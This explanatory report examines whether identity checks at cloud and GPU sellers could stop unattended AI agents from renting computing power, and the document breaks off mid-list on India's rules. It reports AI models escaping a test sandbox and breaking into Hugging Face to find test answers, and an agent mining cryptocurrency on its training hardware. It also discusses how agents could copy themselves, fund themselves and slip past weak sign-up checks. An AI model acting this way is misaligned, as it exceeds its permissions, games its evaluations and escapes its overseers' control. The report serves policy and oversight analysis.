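# Identity checks on rented computing power and AI agents that run without supervision

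## What identity checks on rented computers are, and what an unattended agent is

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a seller's verification of who a customer is, before or during the business relationship. Banks are the best-known users. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), the present US bank rules date to 2003, and the federal government first tried to extend them to companies that rent out computers over the internet through an executive order in January 2021. That order responded to foreign hackers who worked from rented American servers. A second order, in October 2023, also covered the training of large artificial intelligence (AI) models.

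AI agents have since given people another reason to look at such checks. In August 2026, Scientific American defined an agent as an AI model that has tools and works through many steps by itself. The tools may include email, a web browser or the means to write code, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. An unattended agent acts for long periods with no person approving its steps, whether or not a person is responsible for it. It has to run on a computer, and if it can browse the web and make payments, it could in principle rent that computer itself. The seller who opens the account may then be the only human institution it has to deal with.

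### Renting a computer by the hour

A business that needs a powerful computer can open an account with a large cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, rent a machine, use it over the internet and give it back when the job ends. This is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Unlike with most online services, the customer chooses the software. The US Commerce Department's proposed 2024 definition, reproduced by Mayer Brown, covers any product, including free trials, that provides processing, storage or networking on which customers can run their own programs. It excludes chatbot subscriptions because the seller decides what software runs.

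Sellers bill for AI chips by the hour, so they know how much each customer uses even when they don't know what it is for. Egan and Heim (2023) base much of their case on this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A company that rents out a chip can also cut the customer off at any moment, whereas a government cannot recall an exported chip or control what its new owner does with it.

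Renting also suits people who want to hide. Mayer Brown describes how a hacker can erase their trail by switching from one rented server to another. It also says that many rentals go through foreign resellers, who buy from an American company and generally don't track who their own customers are.

### Why large models need GPUs, and what open weights change

A large language model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has set. Running the trained model to produce output is called inference. The model writes in fragments of words, and for each fragment the computer has to fetch parameters from memory and multiply with them. Older designs use all the parameters for each fragment, and many newer ones use a large share. If that comes to 100 gigabytes, an office computer that moves 100 gigabytes a second from memory to processor would write one fragment a second and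 take more than ten minutes to write a page. A graphics processing unit (GPU) in a data centre moves a few thousand gigabytes a second and does thousands of multiplications at once. Small models run well enough on a laptop, but a strong model that has to work through a long task, rereading its own notes as it goes, needs GPUs, which most people have to rent.

Who can stop an AI model depends on who holds its parameters. OpenAI keeps the parameters of its flagship models to itself and runs them on computers it controls, so it can decline a customer's request, close the account or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can copy and run the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies or shut them down. An agent built on a closed model like OpenAI's therefore depends on both the developer and the owner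 of the machine it runs on, while an agent built on an open-weight model depends only on whoever controls the machine. This is why identity checks on rented computers affect open-weight agents more than any others.

### What a bank does when it checks a customer

The bank version has five parts: identify the customer, verify the identity, keep records, watch the account, and refuse or close it if the check fails. Most of the detail is in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that American bank examiners use (BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the law behind the checks). Before it opens an account, a bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number such as a taxpayer or passport number and, for an individual, a date of birth. It then checks these against another source, which can be a passport or driving licence, a company's articles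 of incorporation, or a credit agency's files. Because documents can be forged, the manual encourages banks to look at more than one. The bank keeps the identifying information for five years after the account closes. It must also have written procedures for customers it cannot verify, covering when to turn them away, what they may do while the bank is still checking, and when to close the account.

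Banks also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. Another examiners' manual, FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), lists this among the main ways banks comply with the Act. Egan and Heim note that for a corporate customer, the bank also has to identify the beneficial owners, the people who own or control the company.

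Two features of this system carry over badly to software that acts by itself. First, the bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and the examiners' manual accepts that a bank need not confirm every item of identifying information. Second, the bank checks identity when a customer opens an account. A known customer does not have to prove their identity again for each payment, so whatever happens later under a genuine name is left to monitoring.

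### Carrying the bank model over to computing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper on how governments could halt dangerous AI development, describes applying know-your-customer (KYC) checks to computing as a natural extension of their success in finance. Under its scheme, providers would verify customers' identities, collect documents on the intended AI project, record all use under a named customer and deny large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified.

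The record in finance is more mixed than that, judging by the history recounted by Egan and Heim, who also favour the transfer. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, people broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, still hide owners from investigators. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022. Mayer Brown, whose clients would have to follow any such rule, doubts that bank procedures could transfer wholesale to another industry.

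The early proposals for computing were not aimed at small customers either. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, no US law required cloud companies to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. They wanted the government to learn who was training the most powerful models, and to keep foreign militaries from renting chips they were barred from buying. So they suggested a threshold at about the amount of computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2, and left inference as a question for later. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per GPU, that sum would rent eight GPUs for more than 350 years, so an agent that needs eight GPUs to run would never come near the threshold.

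Yet the same paper contains, in a footnote, an early statement of the idea that a check could stop an agent. Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power, for instance to copy itself. Sellers, they write, should make sure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity. They do not explain in the footnote how a seller would do this for a customer who rents a few machines, and the scheme in the main text would leave that customer unchecked. A check that covered agents would have to start at a much lower level of use, and would therefore apply to many ordinary renters. The Commerce Department's proposal of 29 January 2024 would apply at lower levels of use, requiring a bank-style Customer Identification Program (CIP) for the foreign customers of American IaaS companies.

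### Three situations behind the same order

To the seller, an order placed by an agent can look like any other, with a form, a payment and a request for a machine. What an identity check could achieve depends on who, if anyone, is behind the order.

With a **lent account**, a person or company opens an account and lets an agent use it. A programmer might, for example, let a coding agent start servers and shut them down. Whoever opened the account is responsible for it. This arrangement can still cause minor trouble; *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions an Australian gym-goer who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant. Banks already have rules for who counts as the customer. If a representative opens an account on another person's behalf, the bank must identify the person represented. If someone opens an account for a small child or for a club without legal standing, the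 bank identifies the person who opens it. An AI agent has no legal standing either, so applying either rule to it would identify a person or company as the customer.

An identity check does not stop an agent from renting computers for a genuine customer who has agreed to the arrangement. To stop the agent, the seller would have to notice that software had placed the order and require a person's approval, or hold the agent to a spending limit. Few sellers would want to forbid the practice, because companies have let ordinary programs start and stop rented servers for years.

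A **hidden operator** is a malicious person who runs the agent and hides behind it, using a false name, a shell company or somebody else's account. The agent is a tool, however much of the work it does. Furze, a blogger, mentions in passing a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, and declines to call this rogue AI. The account is not an investigation, but it illustrates the harm. To stop the agent from renting computing power, the seller has to stop the person, either by seeing through the false identity or by recognising a customer it has already expelled. Lawmakers designed bank checks for roughly this kind of opponent, and the 2021 executive order was aimed at the same kind of person.

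**An ownerless agent** is one that no one is responsible for any more, because it escaped or its owner abandoned it. Reports of "rogue" agents in the summer of 2026 mixed up several kinds of activity. Sourbut's October 2026 essay, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, which human criminals also do every day. Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* recounts the best-known case of breaking out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for them, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Sourbut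 says breaking in and breaking out have already happened, but he still regards full escape and insider infiltration as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

Some people dispute that the July models "escaped" in any meaningful sense. Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* quotes a security expert who attributed the failure to the humans who had relaxed the safeguards and underestimated the model, and who saw no evidence that an AI had chosen to leave. Whether the AI chose to leave makes no difference to a seller of computing, who is concerned with whether anybody still controls the agent. In July OpenAI did. It had the models on its own infrastructure and tightened the controls there afterwards.

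An ownerless agent on an open-weight model would not need to escape from anywhere. Someone could download the model, start an agent on a rented machine, give it money to spend and then lose interest or die. The machine keeps running as long as the bills are paid. An agent on a lent account can also become ownerless without anybody deciding that it should. If such an agent were barred from renting, it could neither extend its account nor open a new one once the money or the contract ran out. Requiring a legal person behind each account is most effective here, because the agent has no such person, unless it uses the identity of someone who knows nothing about it. Customer checks also cannot stop an agent that takes computing power without renting it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that one agent mined cryptocurrency on processors meant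 for its own training.

### What a check could achieve

People who call for identity checks often have different results in view, and a check can deliver one without the others.

The simplest result of an identity check is refusal, where the seller turns the customer away. Only refusal literally stops an agent from renting. It is also the most demanding result, because the seller has to tell a bad or missing identity from a good one before any harm has happened.

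Tracing starts after a machine has done damage, when investigators work back from it to a name. This works only if every seller and reseller involved collected accurate records and kept them. A customer who gave a false identity may still leave something to follow, such as the source of a payment.

A seller shuts off a customer by ending the rental. Because it controls the machine, it can do this even if it never learned the customer's name. Identity matters when the seller wants to find the customer's other accounts or keep him from coming back. Egan and Heim therefore want sellers to detect when one customer poses as several, and to share information with one another.

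Deterrence works on the responsible person, because someone whose verified name is on the account has a reason to supervise the agent, cap its spending, or not start it at all. For a lent account, this may be the check's most useful effect. Deterrence has no effect on an ownerless agent, though it could make people less willing to abandon one. It also depends on enforcement, and the Bank of Boston episode suggests that without it, even the institutions that are supposed to run the checks may neglect them.

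The question is whether checking customers' identities could stop an unattended agent, especially one built on an open-weight model, from renting computing power on its own. The answer may differ between large cloud companies and GPU marketplaces such as Akash, Vast.ai and io.net, which match owners of graphics processors with people or programs that want to rent them. Some of these marketplaces are permissionless, meaning anyone with a crypto wallet can use them without an operator approving an account. If an agent that one seller refuses can go to another, the weakest check on the market matters more than the strongest, and the case for identity rules has to rest on tracing, shutdown and deterrence as much as on refusal.

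## How much computing an agent needs, and where it can get it

An identity check on GPU rental can only affect agents that rent GPUs, and many don't need to. Whether an agent needs to rent them depends on the size of its model and on whether someone else will run that model for it.

An agent consists of a model and a control program, often called scaffolding. For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built and tested four early agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The control program sends the model a description of the goal and the available actions, and the model writes the next action. The program carries it out, for example by running a command or opening a web page, adds the result to the history and sends the history back to the model for the next step. Almost any computer can run the control program.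 The model needs far more computing power, but it can run on a different computer. In these tests the control program reached it over the internet.

### The memory that one copy needs

Memory usually determines how many GPUs a model needs, because the whole model has to fit. The memory needed is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, plus working memory. Models commonly use two bytes per parameter, and developers can compress them to half a byte (four bits), usually with some loss of quality. Working memory grows with the length of the text. It mostly holds what the model has already computed about the text, so that the model doesn't have to process it all again for every new fragment, or token.

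Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, measured the actual files at 1,561 gigabytes. Its competitor Runpod explains the difference in *deploying kimi k3 in 4 bit on a single 8xb300 pod*. Only the model's "experts" use four bits per parameter and the rest uses 16, so the average is about four and a half.

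Experts are blocks of parameters that the model uses for some tokens and skips for others. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, so it computes with 104 billion parameters at a time, less than 4% of the total. This makes it fast for its size but doesn't save memory, because the experts it uses change from token to token and all of them have to be available.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, says the easiest way to run the model is on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, calculates that eight B300s hold 2,304 gigabytes, leaving about 743 for working memory once the model is loaded. Eight B200s, the B300's predecessor, are 25 gigabytes short of holding the model. Runpod got it working on eight B300s with room for 128,000 tokens of text, an eighth of what the model can handle.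 Lambda spreads one copy over 16 GPUs to get faster answers, and Hyperstack used 32 of the older H100s. These companies all want to sell GPU time, but their figures for the size of the model's files agree, and anyone can check them by downloading the model.

Moonshot AI has since published a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has the same number of parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so it should need about as much hardware. Huawei has also announced support for it on its own AI systems, so an agent would not need American chips to run it.

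Qwen3.8-27B, an August 2026 model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is at the other end, with 27 billion parameters. They take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and 13.5 at four bits each. ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, an online hardware estimate, gives a total of 17.1 gigabytes for the four-bit version: 12.6 for the parameters (ApX counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes), 2 for a short text of about 8,000 tokens, and 2.5 for the software. The four-bit version therefore fits on one 24-gigabyte card.

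An agent with a long history needs more memory. The model can take in 262,144 tokens, which at ApX's rate of 256 kilobytes per token would add 64 gigabytes, for a total of about 79. That rate looks too high, because it would apply only if all 64 of the model's layers kept a record of every token, and in the design Qwen describes only 16 do. With 16 layers, the total would be about 31 gigabytes. An H100 has 80, so the higher estimate would nearly fill one and the lower would leave most of it free.

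How much an agent loses by using the small model depends on the task. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen, Qwen reports 84.3 for its small model and Moonshot AI reports 84.8 for the larger Kimi K3. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the small model scored 42.2 and the large one 67.5. On JobBench, a set of professional tasks, the scores were 33.4 and 54.3. Each company tested its own model, and for DeepSWE they used different control programs, so small gaps mean little. Still, the small model seems about as good as the large one at operating a computer and considerably worse at software engineering and professional work. Qwen's models of this size are also improving quickly. An earlier one with the same number of parameters scored 63.9 on OSWorld-Verified.

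### The monthly bill

Keeping one copy running for a 30-day month costs the number of GPUs times the hourly price per GPU times 720 hours. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or $2 each. The table gives the cost of three setups at that rate, and at twice that rate to represent a more expensive seller.

| Setup | GPU-hours a month | At $2 per GPU-hour | At $4 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
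| Qwen3.8-27B on one H100 | 720 | $1,440 | $2,880 |
| Kimi K3 on eight B300s | 5,760 | $11,520 | $23,040 |
| Kimi K3 on 32 H100s | 23,040 | $46,080 | $92,160 |

Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour is for the H100 only. Hyperstack is neither a large cloud company nor a marketplace, and those sellers set their own prices. The B300 is a newer and much bigger chip and probably costs more to rent, but eight of them would cost less than Hyperstack's 32 H100s at any price below $8 an hour each. For the small model, a 24-gigabyte card should cost less than an H100.

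An agent could also save money by renting only when it has work to do. Its control program would have to keep running to place the next order, but it could do that on a cheap server. Each new machine would have to download the model again, which for Kimi K3 takes about 20 minutes even at 10 gigabits a second.

### Whether an agent could pay it

Kinniment and colleagues tested AI systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use the money to get more computing power, install itself on new machines, and change its approach when something fails. They did not require the system to break out of its developer's control, because its parameters might already have leaked. An open-weight model's parameters are already public, so getting money is a larger part of what it would have to do.

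There is little solid evidence on what agents earn. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, says that agents have tried to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, new crypto tokens and job applications. It reports that many failed and some succeeded, but gives no amounts. It also warns that hype is very hard to tell from reality here, partly because people can make money with agents by selling guides to doing so. The comparison therefore has to start with the computing bill and work out what an agent would need to earn to cover it.

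At $2 per GPU-hour, the small model costs $48 a day on one H100, and the large one costs $1,536 a day on 32. An abandoned agent with $10,000 and no income would last almost seven months with the small model and six and a half days with the large one. The essay argues that agents should compete well on tasks they can do, because they can afford to work for much less than a person. That is plausible for the small model at $2 an hour, but not for the large one at $64, which is more than most people earn. The large model does better work, but the agent would have to find enough work to fill every hour of the day or share the machine with other agents. A machine of this size can answer many requests at once, and some companies' whole business is sharing such machines among customers.

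### Buying output instead of renting GPUs

An inference service runs models on GPUs that it owns or rents and sells the output by the token. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot AI charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than it charges for K3. ApX lists prices of $0.50 and $3 for the same amounts with Qwen3.8-27B.

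If an agent takes 1,000 steps a day, and at each step the model reads 50,000 tokens of history and writes 500, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 10.5 cents a step, or $3,150 a month. That is about a fifteenth of the price of 32 H100s, so the agent would have to take a step about every six seconds, day and night, to cost as much. With the small model, 1,000 steps a day cost $795 a month. Reading accounts for nearly all of the cost with either model, and many services charge less for text the model has just read, so the real bill could be lower.

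The control program runs on an ordinary small server, which some hosting companies provide for free. The agent never orders a GPU. The inference company may well rent its GPUs from somebody else. If so, it would pass an identity check under its own name, and the agent would be a customer's customer, like the clients of the foreign resellers that Mayer Brown describes. Moonshot AI's licence requires a company that sells Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot AI therefore learns who the biggest sellers are, but not who buys from them.

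An inference service can look for signs of an unsupervised agent, because every request passes through its machines, and it can close the agent's account. But the agent can switch to another model or another company, as *Personality Self-Replicators* points out. When that essay appeared, only the most advanced models could work for long stretches, which limited the choice, but the essay expected open models to catch up. They seem to have done so, at least by their developers' measurements. In Moonshot AI's own tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If several companies sell access to the same open-weight model, an agent refused by one can easily move to another.

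### Copying an agent without its model

The essay is mainly about an agent that spreads by copying only its instructions and memory. Its example is OpenClaw, an open-source control program that became very popular in early 2026. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another by describing its character and what it is supposed to do. Anyone can download the rest. To copy itself, the agent puts these files on another server, installs OpenClaw there and starts it. The copy then uses an inference service to run its model, as the original did.

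In the essay's harmless version of this, Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, it uses her account at a hosting company to create a server, moves its files over and starts the second agent. Alice has lent the agent her account, but the copy could become ownerless if she stopped paying attention or if it moved to a server she does not control.

Kimi K3's files are about 30 million times larger than the text files of such an agent. Over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, sending the model would take two weeks, and sending the agent's files would take a fraction of a second. An agent built on an open-weight model could avoid the upload by having the new machine download the model from a public website, but somebody would still have to provide GPUs to run it. An agent that copies only its text files needs no GPUs of its own, so no GPU seller gets a chance to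 check its identity.

This makes the agent dependent on other companies. The essay says that the host of its server, the inference service, and whoever handles its money could each shut it down. They would first have to notice the agent, which from outside looks like any other small web application that sends requests to a model. The essay recommends that hosting companies watch for servers that make frequent calls to models, and that payment companies consider when to demand stricter KYC checks from agents. It predicts that shutdown would be simple in the easiest cases and very difficult for an agent that combines an open model with a host that has no gatekeeper. A project called Moltbunker advertised hosting of that kind for agents. The essay calls it probably a crypto scam, but says that a working equivalent could appear within a year.

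All of this is a forecast, and the essay reports no case of an agent spreading this way outside human control. It compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and puts it well below the harm from a powerful model that copies its own parameters.

### Computers that nobody rents out

The small model can also run on a home computer. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 27B* offers compressed versions, recommends a four-bit one for most computers, and includes a ready-made command for using it with OpenClaw. ApX estimates that the model fits on an Apple M4 computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. Someone who owns such a machine can keep an agent running for the price of the electricity, without involving a seller. To run Kimi K3, the owner would have to buy a server with eight of the latest GPUs, which is an option for few besides companies. Agents and the people behind them can also use machines they have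 broken into, which customer checks don't cover.

### Which agents a check on GPU rental would meet

An identity check on GPU rental applies to an agent that runs its own copy of a model on rented chips. Buying a model's output is much cheaper for a single agent, so the effect of the check depends on who would still want their own copy.

One reason to rent a machine instead of using an inference service is to change the model. Kinniment and colleagues warned that malicious people could use further training to give a leaked model dangerous abilities, and they could do the same with an open-weight model. Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre. A criminal who trained those skills back in would have to run the altered model himself, because a service that sells the standard version does not offer it. Another reason is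 secrecy, since an inference service can read whatever its customers send. Renting may also be cheaper for anyone with hundreds of agents, who could keep a machine fully used instead of paying by the token.

These reasons apply more to a hidden operator with money than to an ownerless agent with only a few thousand dollars left. They also apply mainly to large models, because a small altered model can run on a desktop computer. For most other agents, the seller who could ask for a name is the inference service or the company that hosts the control program. The 2024 proposed rule would cover the hosting company if it is American and rents the server to a foreign customer, since the rule's definition includes ordinary processing as well as GPUs. The rule would probably not cover the inference service, for the same reason it leaves out chatbot subscriptions.

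## What the large cloud companies check before they rent a GPU

Someone who wants to run their own copy of a large model can rent GPUs from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A new customer has to open an account and then get separate permission to use GPUs. The account step, which the companies call identity verification, mainly establishes that the customer has a working phone number and a valid payment card. The GPU step is stricter, but it concerns how much computing the customer wants, and for what purpose, more than who the customer is.

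### Opening an account

To open an account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer provides an email address, a password, contact details, a payment method and a billing address, and says whether the account is personal or for a business. AWS also sends a code to the customer's phone to enter on the sign-up page. Some customers have to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. AWS usually activates the account within minutes, although it can take up to 24 hours, and it may email the customer to ask for more information. The sign-up steps are the same for businesses and individuals, and they don't include submitting company registration papers.

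This process can run without any employee of the cloud company. In AWS's separate cloud for Europe, for instance, an automated system contacts the customer with the code, according to AWS's guide for new customers there. AWS also advises businesses to register a shared email address and a company phone number, so that they keep access when an employee leaves. This is sensible, but it also means that an account can stay open after the only person who knew what was running on it has left.

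Azure sign-up has four parts: personal details, a phone check, a card check and an agreement, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account*. The customer needs a credit or debit card that is not prepaid, and an account with Microsoft or with GitHub, Microsoft's code storage service. Microsoft says it uses the phone number and the card to confirm that customers are "real people and not bots". It may place a temporary hold of one dollar on the card. Microsoft does not store the phone number as a contact for the account, according to *Create Azure account*, a December 2024 answer on its support forum. The phone check may therefore do more to keep bots out than to help anyone trace a customer later.

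Google Cloud asks for a card or another payment method, places a hold of up to a dollar on it and, in some countries, also verifies the customer's bank account. It says it uses the payment details to verify identity, reduce fraud and create the cloud account. In 2024 it also said it used them to tell people from robots, but its June 2026 list of purposes doesn't include this.

Microsoft's *Azure free account FAQ* says new customers get $200 of free credit for 30 days, and Google gives new customers $300 for 90 days. Partly to prevent abuse, Google doesn't let trial customers attach GPUs to their machines, ask for larger quotas or mine cryptocurrency. To get GPUs, they have to switch to a paid account by clicking an upgrade button and confirming. Google lists no further identity check at that point. Azure customers can skip the trial and pay from the start.

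### Getting permission to use GPUs

A paid account does not automatically include access to GPUs, because each cloud company sets quotas that limit how much of each kind of computing an account can use at once. AWS sets these quotas for each region where it has data centres when a customer opens an account, and it refuses any order that would exceed them, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*.

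For GPU machines, the quota often starts at zero. In *Unable to create an Windows-server 2022 instance with instance type G4dn.xlarge*, a 2024 thread on AWS's support forum, a customer could not start a single GPU machine a few hours after verifying a new account. A guide by TU Delft ICT Innovation, a group at the Dutch technical university, also shows a quota of zero.

The customer then has to request a larger quota. AWS counts GPU quotas in virtual processors (vCPUs) instead of GPUs, according to its *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. A machine with one H100 counts as 16, and a machine with eight B200s as 192. An agent would therefore need a quota of 16 to run the small Qwen3.8-27B on one H100, and about 192 to run Kimi K3 on eight of the newer B300s. The request form has a field for describing the intended use. Once AWS grants the increase, the customer can switch between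 machines in the same family, including those with the H100 and the B200, as long as the total stays within the quota. In effect, AWS limits how much computing the customer can rent without holding them to a particular job.

AWS usually takes between 15 minutes and 48 hours to decide on a request for a higher GPU quota, according to its *GPU instance quota assistant*. It approves small increases automatically and reviews large ones, if a community answer in *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests* is right. During a review, AWS may ask what the machines are for, and may refuse if the purpose is unclear.

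Google Cloud sets a quota for each GPU model in each region and another for all GPUs across all regions, and may raise them as a customer uses more. Some customers struggle to get a quota above zero. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer with an active billing account wanted a single GPU to adapt a Korean speech model, at an estimated $35 to $140 a month. Google's system rejected the request automatically. In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, another customer, miend, got the same result despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff told miend they could do nothing because the project was personal, with no organisation behind it.

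Customers who get their GPUs at once have little reason to post, so these complaints may not be typical. Still, they show that a quota can stop a customer who has already passed the sign-up check. Both customers seem to have wanted very little computing for harmless purposes, so quotas can also block harmless users.

A human employee is most likely to look at an unattended agent's account when the agent requests a large quota. The employee would see a billing history and a project description, and an agent can write the description as well as most people can. An account with no history that requested eight of the latest GPUs would probably look suspicious whoever was behind it, so a reviewer could turn an agent away without realizing it was an agent.

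An agent that buys its model's output from an inference service needs no GPU quota. Google gives every billing account one very small server free each month, which might be enough to run a simple control program.

A customer who can't get a quota can also try a company that specialises in GPUs. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from long contracts that its staff negotiate directly with a few very large customers. Runpod customers add money to an account in advance and then rent by the hour. A seller that takes payment in advance has less reason to worry about who the customer is. AWS, Microsoft and Google usually bill customers after they have used the machines, in effect lending them money. Their checks make most sense as protection against customers who won't pay, so they may not catch a dangerous customer who pays reliably.

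### How much the checks prove

The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a benchmark for identity checks. They are written for federal agencies and for organisations that provide identity services, and do not bind cloud companies. They break an identity check into three steps. First, the organisation works out which single person the applicant claims to be. It then confirms that the evidence is genuine and the details are correct, for example by checking a driving licence against the issuing office's records. Finally, it confirms that the evidence belongs to the applicant, for instance by comparing the applicant's face with the photograph.

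NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. A phone or bank account is fair, a driving licence is strong, and a passport with a chip can be superior. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out what each level of assurance requires.

| Level | Evidence | Link between applicant and evidence | Staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity proofing | None | Not checked | Not needed |
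| Identity assurance level 1 (IAL1) | One item, which can be fair | A code sent to a confirmed address, a face comparison or similar | Not needed |
| IAL2 | One strong and one fair item, two strong items, or one superior item | Stricter checks, usually on every item | Not needed |
| IAL3 | As for IAL2, plus a biometric sample such as a fingerprint | Comparison of the face or another biometric | Needed, on site or through a supervised kiosk |

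From IAL1 upwards, the organisation must also collect a government identifier, such as a passport or social security number, and check the applicant's details against a reliable source.

Cloud sign-up resembles IAL1 in places but falls short of it. At IAL1, an organisation can confirm an applicant by sending a code to a phone, but only after confirming that the number belongs to the person named. In the sign-up steps AWS describes, the code goes to whatever number the customer enters, so it proves only that the customer can receive messages there. NIST also accepts a small payment as proof if the applicant can report the amount, because that takes access to the bank account. A hold on a card at sign-up shows only that the card is valid and that the customer knows its details.

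None of the three companies lists a government identifier among its ordinary sign-up steps. The documented process therefore falls into NIST's lowest category, no identity proofing, which still allows a seller to check some details for other reasons. The companies may run fraud checks that they don't publish, and AWS sometimes asks for more information. Google's bank account check, where it applies, brings a customer closer to IAL1.

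The bank that issued the payment card had to identify its customer, which is why NIST counts a bank account as evidence of identity. The cloud company never sees the bank's records, but investigators can ask for them later. If the card was stolen, though, those records identify the victim.

Higher levels would be harder for an agent to pass, but only IAL3 requires the applicant to appear before another person. NIST designed IAL1 to limit large-scale automated attempts to open accounts, and IAL2 to also resist forged or stolen evidence, but an organisation can run both without any staff taking part. At IAL3, a trained employee watches the applicant give a biometric sample and looks for materials such as putty or glue. Software can't complete this check by itself. A person could do it on the software's behalf, but the result would show only who opened the account, not who or what uses it.

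### Why the seller asks only once

NIST separates proving who someone is from letting them back in. After the identity check, the organisation links the account to a password, a security key or some other means of logging in, and from then on it asks only for that. Banks work in much the same way, as in the earlier example of a known customer making payments, but cloud companies also let customers create credentials for programs.

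Programs use credentials to order machines. At AWS, these can be access keys, which are pairs of codes that a program uses to sign its orders. Google's service accounts belong to a program instead of a person, and Azure's service principals are similar. The account owner decides what each credential allows. A program with the right permissions can start a machine in seconds, and the cloud company doesn't send a code to anyone's phone.

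Customers depend on being able to rent servers automatically. An online shop may have software that adds servers on a busy evening and removes them at night, and a CAPTCHA before each new server would defeat the purpose. Because the system is designed to accept orders from software, an AI agent using a lent account also passes. If a programmer gives a coding agent an access key, AWS receives the same kind of signed order that it would get from the shop's software. AWS can't tell from the signature whether a fixed script or an AI model chose to place the order, or whether the key was stolen.

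Programs can also request larger quotas. AWS accepts such requests from the command line, and Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* includes an example program that monitors an account's quota usage and requests more once usage passes 80%. Google or AWS may refuse, but nobody on the customer's side has to know that the program asked.

### Limits that remain after sign-up

A quota also limits spending, because it caps how many machines can run at once. An account with a quota of eight GPUs at $4 an hour each can't spend more than $23,040 on them in a 30-day month. Google limits free trials more firmly. It stops the machines when the $300 credit runs out or the 90 days end, and deletes them if the customer doesn't upgrade within another 30 days.

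Paid accounts at the large cloud companies have no such fixed end. A customer can set a budget, but by default it only sends a warning while the machines keep running. A customer who wants a hard stop has to arrange one, for example with a program that shuts the machines down when spending reaches a certain amount. The owner can also limit an agent's key so that it can't start GPU machines. A responsible person has to think to set these limits. They are useful for a lent account, but a hidden operator has no reason to use them, and an ownerless agent keeps whatever limits its last owner left in place. Such an agent can usually keep running until its payment card expires or the bank refuses a charge, after which the seller eventually suspends the account.

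Resellers can make identity checks stricter or looser. A reseller that has to pay the cloud company for everything its customers use has a financial reason to know them, and may demand a contract or a deposit. But once it has been paid, it has little reason to care what runs on the machines. The cloud company sees the reseller's account, and the reseller often doesn't track who its customers are, as Mayer Brown pointed out about foreign resellers. An agent that rented a GPU through a reseller would never face the cloud company's sign-up check.

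### India's rules on customer records

In the United States, the 2024 proposed rule would require more of cloud companies, but only for foreign customers. India already requires more for all customers. The *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) from CERT-In, the Indian government's computer emergency response team, apply to data centres, cloud companies, sellers of virtual servers, and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's internet address.

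These companies must record a validated name, address and phone number for each customer. They must also record the following:

- the email address, internet address and time of registration
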